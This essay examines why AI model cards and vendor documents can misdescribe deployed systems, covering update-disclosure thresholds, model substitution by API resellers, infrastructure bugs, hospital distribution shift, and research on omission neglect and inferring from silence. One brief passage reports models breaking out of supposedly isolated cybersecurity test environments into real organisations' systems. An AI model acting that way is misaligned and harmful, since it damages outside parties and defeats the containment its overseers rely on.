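The EU's AI Act already deals with the most serious changes. A provider of a high-risk system needs a new assessment if it changes the system's intended purpose, or makes a change that affects compliance and wasn't planned for in the original assessment. The proposal is meant for the many updates that don't require a new assessment but can still alter how a doctor should read the output.

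It works in three steps. The provider first draws up a list of things to measure, such as accuracy, stability and the effectiveness of human oversight, and decides how to measure each. It then sorts the possible results into a few levels, where a move to another level triggers escalation, such as a reassessment or a return to the old version. Finally, while the system stays within its level, the provider compares the measurements after each update with those from the day of deployment. If *m*(*t*₀) stands for the original measurements and *m*(*tᵢ*) for those after update *i*, the rule is to disclose the update when

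Δ(*m*(*t*₀), *m*(*tᵢ*)) > ε

where Δ is a measure of distance and ε is the threshold. The simplest choice for Δ is to add up the absolute differences. Because the comparison is always with the day of deployment, a series of small updates can't slip past one at a time.

Ferrario and Hatherley illustrate this with an invented system for stroke patients. New software on a hospital network's CT scanners changes the images slightly, so the provider retrains the model. Overall accuracy improves a little, but the system now recommends a transfer to a specialist centre more often for some elderly patients. Under the proposal, doctors would see a short banner saying that recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from before, and could tap for details. Auditors would get a full record.

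The rule can only detect changes in what the provider chose to measure. Suppose, in the same example, that overall accuracy rises from 0.92 to 0.93 and the share of patients over 75 whom the system would transfer rises from 0.30 to 0.38. If the provider tracks both, the distance is 0.09, and a threshold of 0.05 triggers the banner. If it tracks only overall accuracy, the distance is 0.01, and no banner alerts users to the change for older patients. Someone has to think of age in advance, as with model cards. Ferrario and Hatherley offer no general method for choosing the measurements or the threshold, and they leave tests with real users to future work.

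### Which model is answering?

A provider can disclose only the updates it knows about. The triage vendor rents its language model and sees only the text that comes back, so it has to trust that the model is the one named. Researchers have developed tests for whether a service runs the model it advertises.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, sent the same prompts repeatedly to a commercial service and to a reference copy of the model, then compared the answers character by character. If answers from the same source resemble each other noticeably more than answers from different sources do, the service is probably not running the model in the same way. In the summer of 2024 they tested 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's open-weight Llama models. Eleven differed from the weights that Meta had released, and only two of the nine companies disclosed any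 technique that would alter the answers. (Liang co-founded one of the nine, Together AI, which passed every test; the paper declares this.)

Such a difference doesn't prove that a company swapped the model. Providers often store the weights at lower numerical precision to save money, which changes the answers somewhat. But some of the differences were as large as those between entirely different models.

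The results are worse for unofficial resellers, which sell access to well-known models in countries where the developers don't offer it, or at lower prices. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 such services whose addresses appeared in the code behind 187 research papers, and examined three of them closely. Their fingerprinting method sends a fixed set of questions and matches the answers against a database of known models. Of 24 model offerings, 11 matched a different model from the one advertised. In a trial where the researchers knew which model was answering, the method was right 96% of the time, so a few of the 11 could be mistakes. The researchers don't claim to have shown intent. Some offerings matched a newer or larger model than the customer had ordered, which cost-cutting doesn't easily explain.

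For a hospital, the most useful result concerns Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that answered 83.82% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service but about 37% through each of three resellers. The fingerprint matched Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three, so the correct model name did not guarantee the same performance, whatever the cause. Another model, sold by one reseller as "GPT-4o mini", appeared to be Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Qwen2.5-7B scores within two points of the real GPT-4o mini on a standard set of science questions, so a buyer who checked only that score would not have noticed the difference.

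A hospital is unlikely to buy from such a reseller, but it may read papers by researchers who did. The scores published in those papers may come from a different model than the one named.

Detection is harder when a provider swaps the model for only some requests. TokenRhythm Technologies developed a test for this and describes it in *API-TAIL* (2026). The paper points out that honest providers also change settings and add standing instructions, usually without documenting them, so a test has to tolerate harmless variation. When the company calibrated two earlier tests to do so, including an adapted version of Gao and colleagues', neither could detect a provider that swapped the model for 10% of 200 requests. The company's test looks for individual answers that remain improbable under the advertised model after an adjustment for the whole batch. It caught a 10% swap at least 69% of the time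 in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and request settings.

The test caught no substitutions in one combination, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform with ordinary user settings. A deployer would want to detect this kind of unannounced version change. The test also requires a copy of the advertised model's weights, so the triage vendor couldn't use it on a closed model.

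### Faults that the developer missed

Sometimes even the developer doesn't know whether the document describes the system that is running. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently degraded its Claude models' answers between August and early September 2025. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the service sent some requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters or broken code into some outputs, and picked lower-quality responses too often. One bug affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, according to a company notice that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted.

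Users complained, but the problem at first looked like normal variation (InfoQ, 2025). Anthropic conceded that it had taken too long to notice the problem, but denied ever lowering quality because of demand or server load. Nothing in this account suggests that the models' system cards had become false, since the cards described the models and the faults were in the infrastructure that delivered the answers. Threshold disclosure wouldn't have helped much, because it depends on measurements that detect the change.

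### A different hospital

Even when the configuration and version match the description, the patients may differ from those the system was developed on. The best-known example predates today's language models. Epic, a large American maker of health-record software, sold hospitals a model that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had developed the model on records from three health systems. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested it on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital.

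Epic's documentation gave the model a score of 0.76 to 0.83, where 1 means that it always ranks a patient with sepsis above one without, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Wong and colleagues measured 0.63. At a typical alert setting, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients in hospital. The two groups defined sepsis differently, so the change of hospital doesn't explain the whole gap.

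The health news outlet STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had overhauled the model and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. This is sensible, but each hospital ends up with a slightly different model, so no single figure from the vendor describes them all, and each hospital would need to test its own copy. Hatherley gives the example of a doctor who works at two hospitals, enters the same symptoms into what seems to be the same system, and gets two different diagnoses.

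Developers can also be wrong about the environment their own tests run in. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that, during cybersecurity evaluations, models had broken into real organisations' computer systems from test environments that were supposed to be isolated. An honest report on such an evaluation, written before the discovery, would have described the environment as isolated, and a safety board reading it would have had no way to find the mistake.

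## Why do readers take a partial description for the whole?

Although the hospital's safety board could not have discovered a fault in somebody else's test environment, it could have noticed that the vendor's model card didn't mention children, because every member knew that children come to emergency departments. People often overlook a missing fact that they could easily have thought of, and psychologists have studied this failure since at least the 1970s.

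### A diagram with missing branches

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed students a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to analyse risk, in which each branch is a category of things that could go wrong. Theirs showed why a car might fail to start. It had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every hundred failures came from each branch.

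Some of the students received a shortened diagram, without the branches for the starting system, ignition and mischief. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that the instructions warned everyone that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". The shortened diagram also still covered the removed causes, since a faulty ignition is one of the "other problems".

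Students with the full diagram attributed 19.5% of failures to the starting system, 14.4% to the ignition, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to other problems. These add up to 46.8%, so students with the shortened diagram should have put about that much under "all other problems", but they put 14.0%.

| Cause | Full diagram (93 students) | Shortened diagram (29 students) | Full diagram, rescaled without the removed causes |
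|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | 43.2% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | 31.6% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | 12.4% |
| Starting system | 19.5% | Removed | – |
| Ignition | 14.4% | Removed | – |
| Mischief | 5.1% | Removed | – |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 12.8% |

The last column, calculated from the first, gives the share each cause would have if the removed causes didn't exist and the remaining ones grew in proportion to fill the gap. The students' answers are very close to these shares. Of the 39 percentage points for the removed causes, only about six went to "all other problems", and the rest went to the three causes the students could still see.

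Another group, whose diagram lacked the battery, fuel and engine branches, did somewhat better. They put 22.7% under "all other problems" but should have put 61.1%.

The researchers repeated the study with professional car mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average. Judging by the answers of mechanics who saw the full diagram, those who saw the shortened one should have put 44.1% under "all other problems". They put 21.5%, less than half of that. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "all other problems", while students with the same diagram moved only 16%. But just 29 mechanics took part.

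In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. This is more worrying than the misplaced percentages, because if readers of AI documents behave the same way, a card with a short list of hazards will make the whole system look safer, as well as making those hazards look like the main ones.

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that splitting one branch of a diagram into two made the cause it represented seem more important, whereas adding detail to the branches changed people's estimates only slightly. In *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, Koehler, Brenner and Tversky describe a more general effect in which people usually judge an event more probable when a description spells out its components, and less probable when it spells out the alternatives. A vendor that lists each of its product's strengths separately but groups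 all the weaknesses under "other limitations" might therefore mislead readers without omitting anything.

### Guessing an average

The students might have gone wrong because they never thought of the ignition, or because they thought of it but misjudged how often it fails. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) reports an experiment designed to separate these possibilities.

A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, with repeats allowed, and participants estimated the average of the six. They first saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them more of the numbers, mainly ones that agreed with their guess. After a guess of "above", it showed every remaining number over 100, and it added lower ones only if there were fewer than three of those. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about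 it correctly before they could start. They also earned more money for accurate estimates.

In one round, participants saw 150 and, if they guessed "above", then saw 110, 150 and 110. Two numbers stayed hidden. Both had to be below 100, since the computer would otherwise have shown them, and a number below 100 is equally likely to be 50, 70 or 90, so the best guess for each is 70. The right estimate is therefore

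(150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110.

Someone who forgets about the hidden numbers and averages the four visible ones gets 130.

A control group did the same task, except that the computer also displayed a 70 for each hidden number below 100 and a 130 for each hidden number above it. These participants had the same information as those who had to work out the hidden numbers themselves, but their estimates in this round averaged 109.8, compared with 119.4 for the others.

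Enke measures the error with a parameter χ (the Greek letter chi). Let *b*ᴮ stand for the correct estimate, *b*ᴺ for the average of the visible numbers and ε for random error. A participant's estimate *b* is then

*b* = (1 − χ)*b*ᴮ + χ*b*ᴺ + ε.

A participant with χ = 0 corrects fully for the hidden numbers, and one with χ = 1 ignores them. An estimate of 119.4 in this round corresponds to a χ of about 0.47.

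An average near the middle could mean that everyone makes half of the correction, so Enke worked out which value of χ best fitted each participant's answers over eight rounds. For 60% of participants, it was 0 or 1. Only 53% answered consistently enough to have a recognisable method, but 87% of those either corrected fully or ignored the hidden numbers completely. The inconsistent participants also neglected the hidden numbers on average.

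Enke calls the error the "what you see is all there is" heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people treat the information in front of them as complete. Enke ran further versions of the experiment to test whether some participants had simply found the mathematics too hard.

In one version, the computer picked four of eight numbers at random to show. The selection no longer introduced any bias, so participants could count each hidden number as 100, the average of all the possible draws. They still ignored the hidden numbers about as much as before, though this neglect should have disappeared if it came from difficulty in correcting for the computer's selection.

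Other versions varied how hard the visible numbers were to average but kept the hidden ones equally easy to work out. The only possible number below 100 was now 70, so participants who had guessed "above" could work out that every hidden number was 70. Some of them saw four identical numbers, such as four 130s, and others had to average 150, 104, 148 and 114. Neglect was 0.2 to 0.3 higher on the χ scale among participants with the harder numbers. It was also higher when participants had to average six numbers rather than two.

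Enke argues that people busy with arithmetic have less attention left for asking what is missing. The pattern would be similar if participants knew about the hidden numbers but skipped them to save effort. However, participants given the harder version spent longer on the problems, so they don't seem to have been saving effort overall.

The last version added a hint telling participants to pay attention to the numbers that the computer didn't show. The hint made none of the calculations easier, yet average neglect fell from 0.50 to 0.30 and the median from 0.50 to 0.10. A reminder can only work this well if many people could have corrected their estimates but hadn't thought to. When Enke asked some participants directly what ten numbers would average if all of them were above 100, or all below, almost 80% answered correctly.

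The main problem seems to be that missing items don't come to mind. But some neglect remained even with the hint, and Enke concludes that part of the group also had trouble with the logic.

Participants who first completed six extra practice rounds, learning the true averages as they went, showed as much neglect afterwards as people who had not practised. In an earlier series of experiments, participants could revise their estimates after seeing those of two other people who had received the same numbers, but they mostly kept their own. This is discouraging for a safety board that relies on discussion to catch its mistakes, although the participants saw only each other's estimates and could not exchange reasons.

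### Confidence with half the facts

People who don't think of the missing facts have no particular reason to feel unsure. *The illusion of information adequacy* (Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher, 2024) tested whether they feel unsure anyway. It defines the illusion as the tacit assumption that one has enough information to understand a situation.

The researchers gave 1,261 Americans an article about a fictional school whose water supply was drying up. The school could stay where it was and hope for rain, or merge with another school. A control group read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral fact. The other participants read the neutral fact and only one set of arguments. Everyone then recommended what the school should do.

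In the control group, 55% recommended a merger. That share was about 33 percentage points higher among people who read only the arguments for merging, and about 32 points lower among those who read only the arguments against.

People who had only half of the arguments rated the adequacy of their information as highly as the control group did, and considered themselves just as competent to decide. They were more confident that their recommendation was the best one, averaging 71 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 65 in the control group. All of the groups expected most other people to agree with them.

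The adequacy rating is weaker evidence than it looks because it combines five questions, including whether the article was relevant, believable and trustworthy, and a one-sided article can be all three. People also answered a separate question about whether they understood enough of the key details to make a good decision, which is a more direct test. Their average answer was about two-thirds of the way up the scale in every group, however many arguments they had read.

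Half of the people with one-sided articles then read a second article containing the arguments they had missed. Gehlbach and colleagues had predicted that they would stick to their first opinion. Most did, but about a third changed their minds. Among everyone who read the second article, 52% now favoured a merger, close to the control group's 55%, and their confidence dropped from 71 to 67. This is fairly good news for reviewers, because it suggests that people can still correct an opinion based on a partial account once they get the rest. Gehlbach and colleagues suspect that the second article worked because nobody had strong prior views about an invented school. A hospital manager who has spent a year arguing for the triage assistant might be harder to persuade.

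The participants arguably made no mistake, since nothing in the article indicated that half of the arguments were missing. Gehlbach and colleagues accept this as a limitation, but reply that people in real situations often can't tell what they are missing either. An experiment with readers who know their information is one-sided would be a fairer test of their judgment.

### One side of a lawsuit

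Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) ran such an experiment in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*. They wrote short summaries of six legal cases and recruited a "jury" of students, who read the arguments for both sides and voted individually. Other students read the background to each case, either alone or with one side's arguments, and predicted how many of twenty jurors had voted for the plaintiff, the side that brings the case.

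The researchers made it as easy as they could for the students to allow for the missing side. They told the students repeatedly, in writing and aloud, that the jurors had read more than the students had. The lawyers' arguments added no facts to the background and were easy to guess from it. In one case, a drugstore manager ordered a union representative off the shop floor and then had him arrested. Anyone who reads the representative's complaint of harassment can guess that the store will claim a right to set the rules.

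On average, students who had read only the plaintiff's arguments predicted 12.3 votes out of twenty for the plaintiff, while those who had read only the defendant's arguments predicted 9.5. The jurors, predicting each other's votes, gave 11.3. In two of the cases, the researchers replaced the written arguments with filmed speeches by actors, and the gap between people who had heard different sides grew from about three votes to about five.

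Students also gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number of votes. Those who had heard only one side should have given a wider range than the jurors, because they faced all of the jurors' uncertainty and also didn't know what the other side would argue. Their range was slightly narrower, at 10.4 votes compared with the jurors' 11.1. Their predictions were no more accurate than the jurors', and in some conditions less accurate.

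Brenner and colleagues explain this by coherence. People feel confident when their information points in one direction, and one side's case usually does. The paper contrasts this result with an older study by Oskamp, in which people grew more confident as they received more information, although their accuracy hardly changed. The information Oskamp added mostly agreed with what people already had. Confidence seems to depend more on whether the facts agree than on how many there are. This would also explain why Gehlbach's control group felt less sure, even though they had twice as many arguments, because those arguments conflicted.

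A vendor's model card is usually coherent because one company wrote it about its own product. Suppose the triage vendor's card lists good agreement with a senior nurse, fast answers and few complaints. A second card lists the same findings, plus poor performance with patients who don't speak English. If the courtroom results apply to documents, the safety board will be more confident after reading the first card, even though it contains less information.

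The last of these experiments helps explain the bias. Before making a prediction, half of the students said whether they expected the other side's arguments to be stronger or weaker than the ones they had read. Their predictions differed by 2.7 votes depending on which side they had read, compared with 7.1 votes among students who weren't asked. The students who were asked rated the unseen arguments as only slightly weaker, which suggests that the others had mostly failed to consider the missing side rather than underrated it. As in Enke's experiment, people already had the knowledge they needed.

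### Understanding how something works

In a related error, the *illusion of explanatory depth*, people think they understand how things work better than they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the original experiments, which Rozenblit and Keil published in 2002. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper or a can opener. They then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them, answered a question that required real knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated themselves again, their ratings were lower. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as national capitals), film plots, or procedures (such as cooking pasta). Later researchers have reported the illusion in experts too.

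One reason, according to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, is that people may confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works. Someone pairing a phone with a speaker who asks "How does this work?" usually wants to know which buttons to press. A nurse who has used the triage assistant for a month knows how to use it well, and might easily feel that she also knows how it reaches its answers.

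The illusion of explanatory depth is easy to confuse with omission neglect, the error that the students with the shortened diagram made. Readers who make that error fail to notice what a description leaves out, while readers under the illusion of explanatory depth overestimate their own understanding. A board member could correctly explain how the assistant retrieves the hospital's protocol and still not notice that the card leaves out children. Another could know every gap in the vendor's testing and wrongly believe that she understands why the model classifies jaw pain as it does. Asking people to explain the system should expose the second member's mistake but not the first's.

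The two errors may reinforce each other, though this is a guess. Someone who feels she understands a system has less reason to ask what its description leaves out. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that faith in an authoritative source can strengthen the illusion of depth, as when readers mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one. It also predicts that easy access to answers from search engines and AI will make such illusions more common. It doesn't report an experiment on AI documents.

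### Other explanations for the missing branches

The students with the shortened diagram may have had a sensible reason for giving "all other problems" so little weight. They may have trusted whoever drew the diagram to know about cars and include the important causes. On this view, any mistake lay with the researchers who had removed the branches. If the same is true of AI documents, their readers reason quite well and go wrong only when an author leaves out something important.

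Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this explanation against two others. They varied what participants were told about the diagram to make it more or less credible. If trust in the author explained the low estimates for "all other problems", a less credible diagram should have raised them. Participants did have clear expectations of what a credible fault tree looks like, but none of the underestimation came from credibility.

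The second explanation was ambiguity about which branch a cause belongs to. Leaving the headlights on overnight might count as a battery problem or as an "other" problem, and a student who puts it under "battery" hasn't forgotten anything. Russo and Kolzow measured this by having participants sort causes into categories. They found that ambiguity accounts for some of the effect, so part of what looks like neglect in the original study was probably disagreement about labels.

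The explanation with the strongest support was availability. People judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind. A specific branch on a diagram prompts examples, but a branch labeled "All other problems" doesn't make people think of the ignition. Slovic and colleagues cite a real-life parallel from Kates's research on flood plains, where residents tended to treat the worst flood they had recently experienced as the worst that could happen. Russo and Kolzow conclude that biased availability is a broad threat to estimates of likelihood, and Enke's later findings from a quite different task agree.

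Forgetting may not be the full explanation, however. In one experiment in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), people who came up with fewer reasons for a failure gave a higher share to "all other problems" than people who came up with more. If forgetting were the only factor, the people with longer lists should have given the higher share. The paper suggests that coming up with many reasons is hard, and that people take the difficulty as a sign that such causes are rare. In two further experiments, this difficulty influenced people who knew little about the subject, while the causes themselves influenced people who knew more.

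The same research found that greater knowledge of the subject reduced the bias but did not remove it. The mechanics' results fit this finding, since they did better than the students but still fell well short.

### From car diagrams to model cards

None of these experiments used an AI document, and almost all of the participants were students or members of the public, with the mechanics as the main exception. The claim that a hospital safety board will overlook omissions in a model card is therefore an inference, and so is applying these findings to the triage assistant above. The inference assumes that judging a product from its card is similar enough to estimating percentages or averages, and that professionals making real decisions together behave enough like individuals in a short experiment.

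The second assumption is more doubtful. Enke's participants spent less than a minute on each estimate, and Gehlbach's knew that no real school depended on their answer. A safety board may have weeks to decide. Its members can question the vendor, consult a checklist and ask colleagues with different training, and they may be held responsible for any harm. This ought to make them more careful.

Slovic and colleagues, however, cite a study in which seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each engineer also gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height. If the ranges had been realistic, about half should have contained it, but none did. The study tested overconfidence, not omission neglect, but it suggests that experience and responsibility don't automatically make experts cautious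 when they go beyond their data.

In other ways, the board's task is harder than the laboratory tasks. Enke's participants knew how many numbers were missing and what rule the computer had used to hide them. The students with the shortened diagram could see a line marked "all other problems", and Brenner's students knew exactly whose arguments they hadn't read. Readers of a model card often have none of this help. Enke's results also suggest that people reading a demanding document have less attention left for what is missing, but he varied only the difficulty of some arithmetic, so a forty-page safety report may not have the same effect.

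Some evidence points the other way. Brenner and colleagues mention several studies in which people judged objects from lists of attributes and seemed to replace a missing value with a below-average one. They then rated products with incomplete descriptions lower than products with full ones. Perhaps people notice a gap more easily when they expect a value there. If so, a card with an empty field for "patients under sixteen" would worry a safety board more than a card without the field. Whether a reader who notices a gap should assume the worst depends on why the author might have left it.

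The findings on expertise suggest that readers notice some gaps more easily than others. An emergency doctor on the board sees sick children every week and may well ask whether the vendor tested the assistant on them. A member would need to know that vendors sometimes combine several models in one product to ask about a fallback model, and a board of doctors, nurses and managers may have nobody who knows this.

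## When is a document's silence evidence that nothing is there?

A board member who notices that the vendor's card never mentions children can't tell from that alone whether the vendor tested the assistant with children and found nothing worth reporting, or never tested it with them. The card's silence about a fault is good evidence that the fault doesn't exist only if the vendor would probably have found and reported it if it did.

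### The rule

Bayes's theorem, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this precise. One possible fault is that the assistant underrates how urgently feverish toddlers need care. Let *p* be the probability of this fault before anyone reads the card, and *s* the probability that the card omits the fault if it exists.

The card can be silent in two ways. Either the fault exists and the card omits it, which has probability *ps*, or the fault doesn't exist, which has probability 1 − *p*. (This assumes that vendors don't report imaginary faults.) The probability of the fault after silence is the first case's share of the total:

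P(fault | silence) = *ps* / (*ps* + 1 − *p*).

Suppose *p* is 0.3, so that 300 of every 1,000 assistants like this one have the fault. These figures are invented, because no hospital could look up the real ones. If vendors are so thorough that *s* is only 0.05, 15 of the 300 faulty assistants come with a card that doesn't mention the fault, as do all 700 sound ones. The probability that an assistant with such a card has the fault is then 15/715, or about 2%. If *s* is 0.79, 237 faulty assistants come with such a card, and the probability is 237/937, or about 25%. The board started at 30%, so it has learned very little in the second case.

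An *s* of 0.79 may sound like gross negligence, but fairly ordinary lapses can produce it. Before the fault can appear in the card, someone has to look for it by testing the assistant on toddlers, the test has to find it, and the vendor has to report it. Say the chances of these steps, each assuming that the previous one succeeded, are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. Then

1 − *s* = 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21.

To bring *s* down to 0.05, each step would have to succeed about 98% of the time.

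The vendor's honesty affects only the last step, reporting what it found. If the vendor were certain to report any fault it found, the probability of the fault after silence would drop from 25% to 23%. If it were instead certain to test toddlers, with everything else unchanged, the probability would drop to 20%. A board that checks only whether the vendor is trustworthy therefore overlooks a more important factor, whether the vendor tested toddlers at all. An honest statement that the vendor tested toddlers and found no such problem would lower the probability to about 15%. The remaining risk comes from the test, which misses the fault four times in ten.

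### Ten possible faults

Small doubts about individual faults add up, because an assistant can go wrong in many ways. Suppose there are ten possible faults, each independent and with a prior probability of 0.3, and the card mentions none of them. If *s*, the probability that the card omits a fault that exists, is 0.05, the chance that the assistant has at least one of the faults is 1 − (1 − 0.021)¹⁰, or about 19%. If *s* is 0.79, the chance is 1 − (1 − 0.253)¹⁰, or about 95%.

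Before anyone read the card, the chance that the assistant had at least one of the faults was 97%. The board could read the less thorough vendor's card line by line, correctly judge each fault unlikely, and still approve an assistant that almost certainly has at least one.

Real faults are seldom independent, and neither are omissions, because a vendor that didn't look for one fault probably didn't look for the others. Suppose half of all vendors look for all ten faults and the other half look for none, with the chances of finding and reporting a fault as before. A vendor that looks will report an existing fault with probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. Its card will therefore omit any one fault, whether absent or unreported, with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.58 = 0.874, and all ten with probability 0.874¹⁰, or 0.26. A vendor that doesn't look will always omit all ten, so 1/(1 + 0.26), or about 79%,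 of the cards that mention no faults come from vendors that never looked. Such a card should make the board more doubtful that the vendor tested for faults, even though each omission, taken alone, slightly lowers the probability of that fault.

### When length matters

A document's length helps to estimate *s* only if vendors that would have reported a problem with toddlers write longer documents than vendors that wouldn't. A document can be long because its author ran many tests on patients, but also because a lawyer added disclaimers or because it includes a long section on the underlying model's weapons risks. The disclaimers and the weapons section don't make the vendor any more likely to have reported a problem with toddlers.

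Suppose there are two equally common types of vendor, a careful one with an *s* of 0.05 and a careless one with an *s* of 0.79. If the board can't tell them apart and the card doesn't mention the fault, the probability that the fault is present is about 15%. If careful vendors write a long card 90% of the time and careless ones 80% of the time, since both start from the same template, seeing a long card leaves that probability near 15%.

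Suppose instead that the card admits a smaller, similar fault, such as lower accuracy with patients over 75. Careful vendors might admit this 60% of the time and careless ones 10%. The admission would make it much more likely that the vendor is careful, and the probability of the toddler fault would fall to about 6%. It is informative because it shows that the vendor compared age groups and was willing to publish a bad result. It would be less informative about a fault in the filters, which different people may have tested.

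### "I would have heard about it by now"

People often infer from silence that nothing has happened. Someone who has read nothing about the mayor resigning, for example, concludes that the mayor is still in office. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg gave the standard account of this reasoning, and the title of Goldberg's *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011) states its central premise. On this account, the belief depends on other people's coverage of the topic. Someone must be following the mayor's affairs and reliably finding out and reporting what happens. Enough time must also have passed for the news to come out, and the news must have been likely to reach this particular person.

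The first two requirements correspond to the chances of looking, finding and reporting in the calculation above, and the other two add to it. A card issued on the day of release cannot include faults that emerge later in use, so silence is stronger evidence in a card that is two years old and regularly revised, provided that somebody has been collecting complaints. A vendor may also have reported the toddler problem in release notes that go to the hospital's software team, so the board's *s* should include the chance that a published warning never reaches the board.

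A card's silence about a fault is evidence against the fault whenever *s*, the probability of silence if the fault exists, is below 1. This follows from the *law of likelihood*, which the philosopher of science Elliott Sober uses to assess the familiar slogan that absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence. Under this law, an observation favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. A silent card has probability 1 if there is no fault, so the ratio is 1/*s*, which is 20 for the thorough vendor and about 1.3 for the other. The slogan is therefore false if taken literally, but a ratio of 1.3 is so weak that the slogan is decent practical advice for most silent documents. Sober's main example is the fossil record. Finding a creature intermediate between two species supports common ancestry, but failing to find one may count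 only slightly against it, because few animals leave fossils.

Scientists sometimes treat missing evidence as evidence of absence even when they had little hope of finding any. Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, argues that this is normal in the sciences of the deep past and that a purely probabilistic account can't make sense of it. Brewer instead proposes that scientists may appeal to missing evidence because doing so gives them a framework for investigating related assumptions, such as whether the evidence would have survived. This seems right about research, where the next step is more investigation. It would justify the hospital in asking the vendor whether its tests included toddlers, but not in approving the assistant in the meantime.

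### Silence in conversation and in databases

People readily draw conclusions from silence, even though such conclusions are often weak, partly because doing so works well in conversation. Paul Grice, a philosopher of language, proposed that people in conversation normally assume that the other person is cooperating, and that a cooperative speaker follows a *maxim of quantity*, which is to give as much information as the exchange requires and no more. If a colleague asks who came to a meeting and hears "Ana and Tom", she can conclude that nobody else did, because a cooperative speaker who knew of a third person would have named them.

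By the same principle, silence about a quality can suggest that it is lacking. In one of Grice's examples, a teacher writing a reference for a student who has applied for a job in philosophy praises only his English and his attendance. The reader concludes that the student is no good at philosophy. If a model card describes an assistant as fast and easy to use but doesn't mention its accuracy, readers might be right to conclude that the assistant is inaccurate.

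Both inferences require a speaker who knows the missing fact and is free to share it. In another of Grice's examples, someone planning a trip to France asks where a friend lives and is told only that it is somewhere in the south. The natural conclusion is that the person answering doesn't know which town, since naming one would have meant guessing. The triage vendor may likewise have said nothing about training data because it doesn't know the details.

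A model card also differs from a conversation because its author doesn't know who is asking. A company that rents the same model to law firms, schools and triage vendors can't tell how much information "the exchange requires", because its readers need different things. Even a cooperative author will leave out facts that matter to some of them. The board can get closer to a conversation by asking the vendor a direct question, because an evasive answer to "Did you test it on toddlers?" is far more revealing than a card that doesn't mention toddlers.

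Computer scientists have a stricter version of the same convention. An airline's database lists all its flights, so a customer who finds no entry for a direct flight from Vancouver to Toulouse concludes that there isn't one. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) calls this the *closed-world assumption*: the system treats as false any statement it can't prove from the database. Under the *open-world assumption*, the system treats such a statement as unknown.

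Reiter illustrates the difference with a table of four teachers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, in which *a* and *b* teach a student called B. Asked who doesn't teach B, a system that makes the open-world assumption can't name anyone, because the table contains no negative facts. A system that makes the closed-world assumption answers *c* and *d*. Most people would want that answer, and the closed-world assumption saves a lot of space, since negative facts usually far outnumber positive ones. People who write model cards face the same problem.

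But Reiter states that the convention requires complete knowledge of the domain. If the person who compiled the table hadn't known whether *a* teaches a student called C, readers would have taken the missing entry to mean "no" when the compiler simply didn't know. Reiter thought that most databases meet the condition, and an airline does know its own flights. A vendor meets it for a few topics, such as the languages its screens support or the hospital records its software can open, but not for the assistant's faults.

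When knowledge is partial, treating whatever can't be proved as false can even produce a contradiction. Suppose a database records that *a* or *b* has some property, but not which one. The system can't prove that *a* has the property, so it concludes that *a* lacks it. It concludes the same about *b*, which contradicts the record. A reader of the triage card could reach a similar contradiction. Suppose that, according to the card, one of two models answers each request, but the card doesn't specify which one answers requests about children. A reader who treats every unstated fact as false would have to conclude that neither does.

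Conclusions drawn from a document's silence are also provisional. In ordinary deductive logic, adding facts never invalidates a conclusion that already followed. The textbook section *Complete Knowledge Assumption* explains that in logics that treat unproved statements as false, a new fact can invalidate an earlier conclusion. A board that approved the assistant partly because its card mentioned no fallback model should therefore reopen the decision when release notes mention one. To do that, it would need to have recorded the omission as a reason for the approval.

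### Why sellers might reveal everything

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that sellers will hardly ever stay silent about what they know, even when no law requires disclosure, because buyers will assume the worst of a seller who says nothing.

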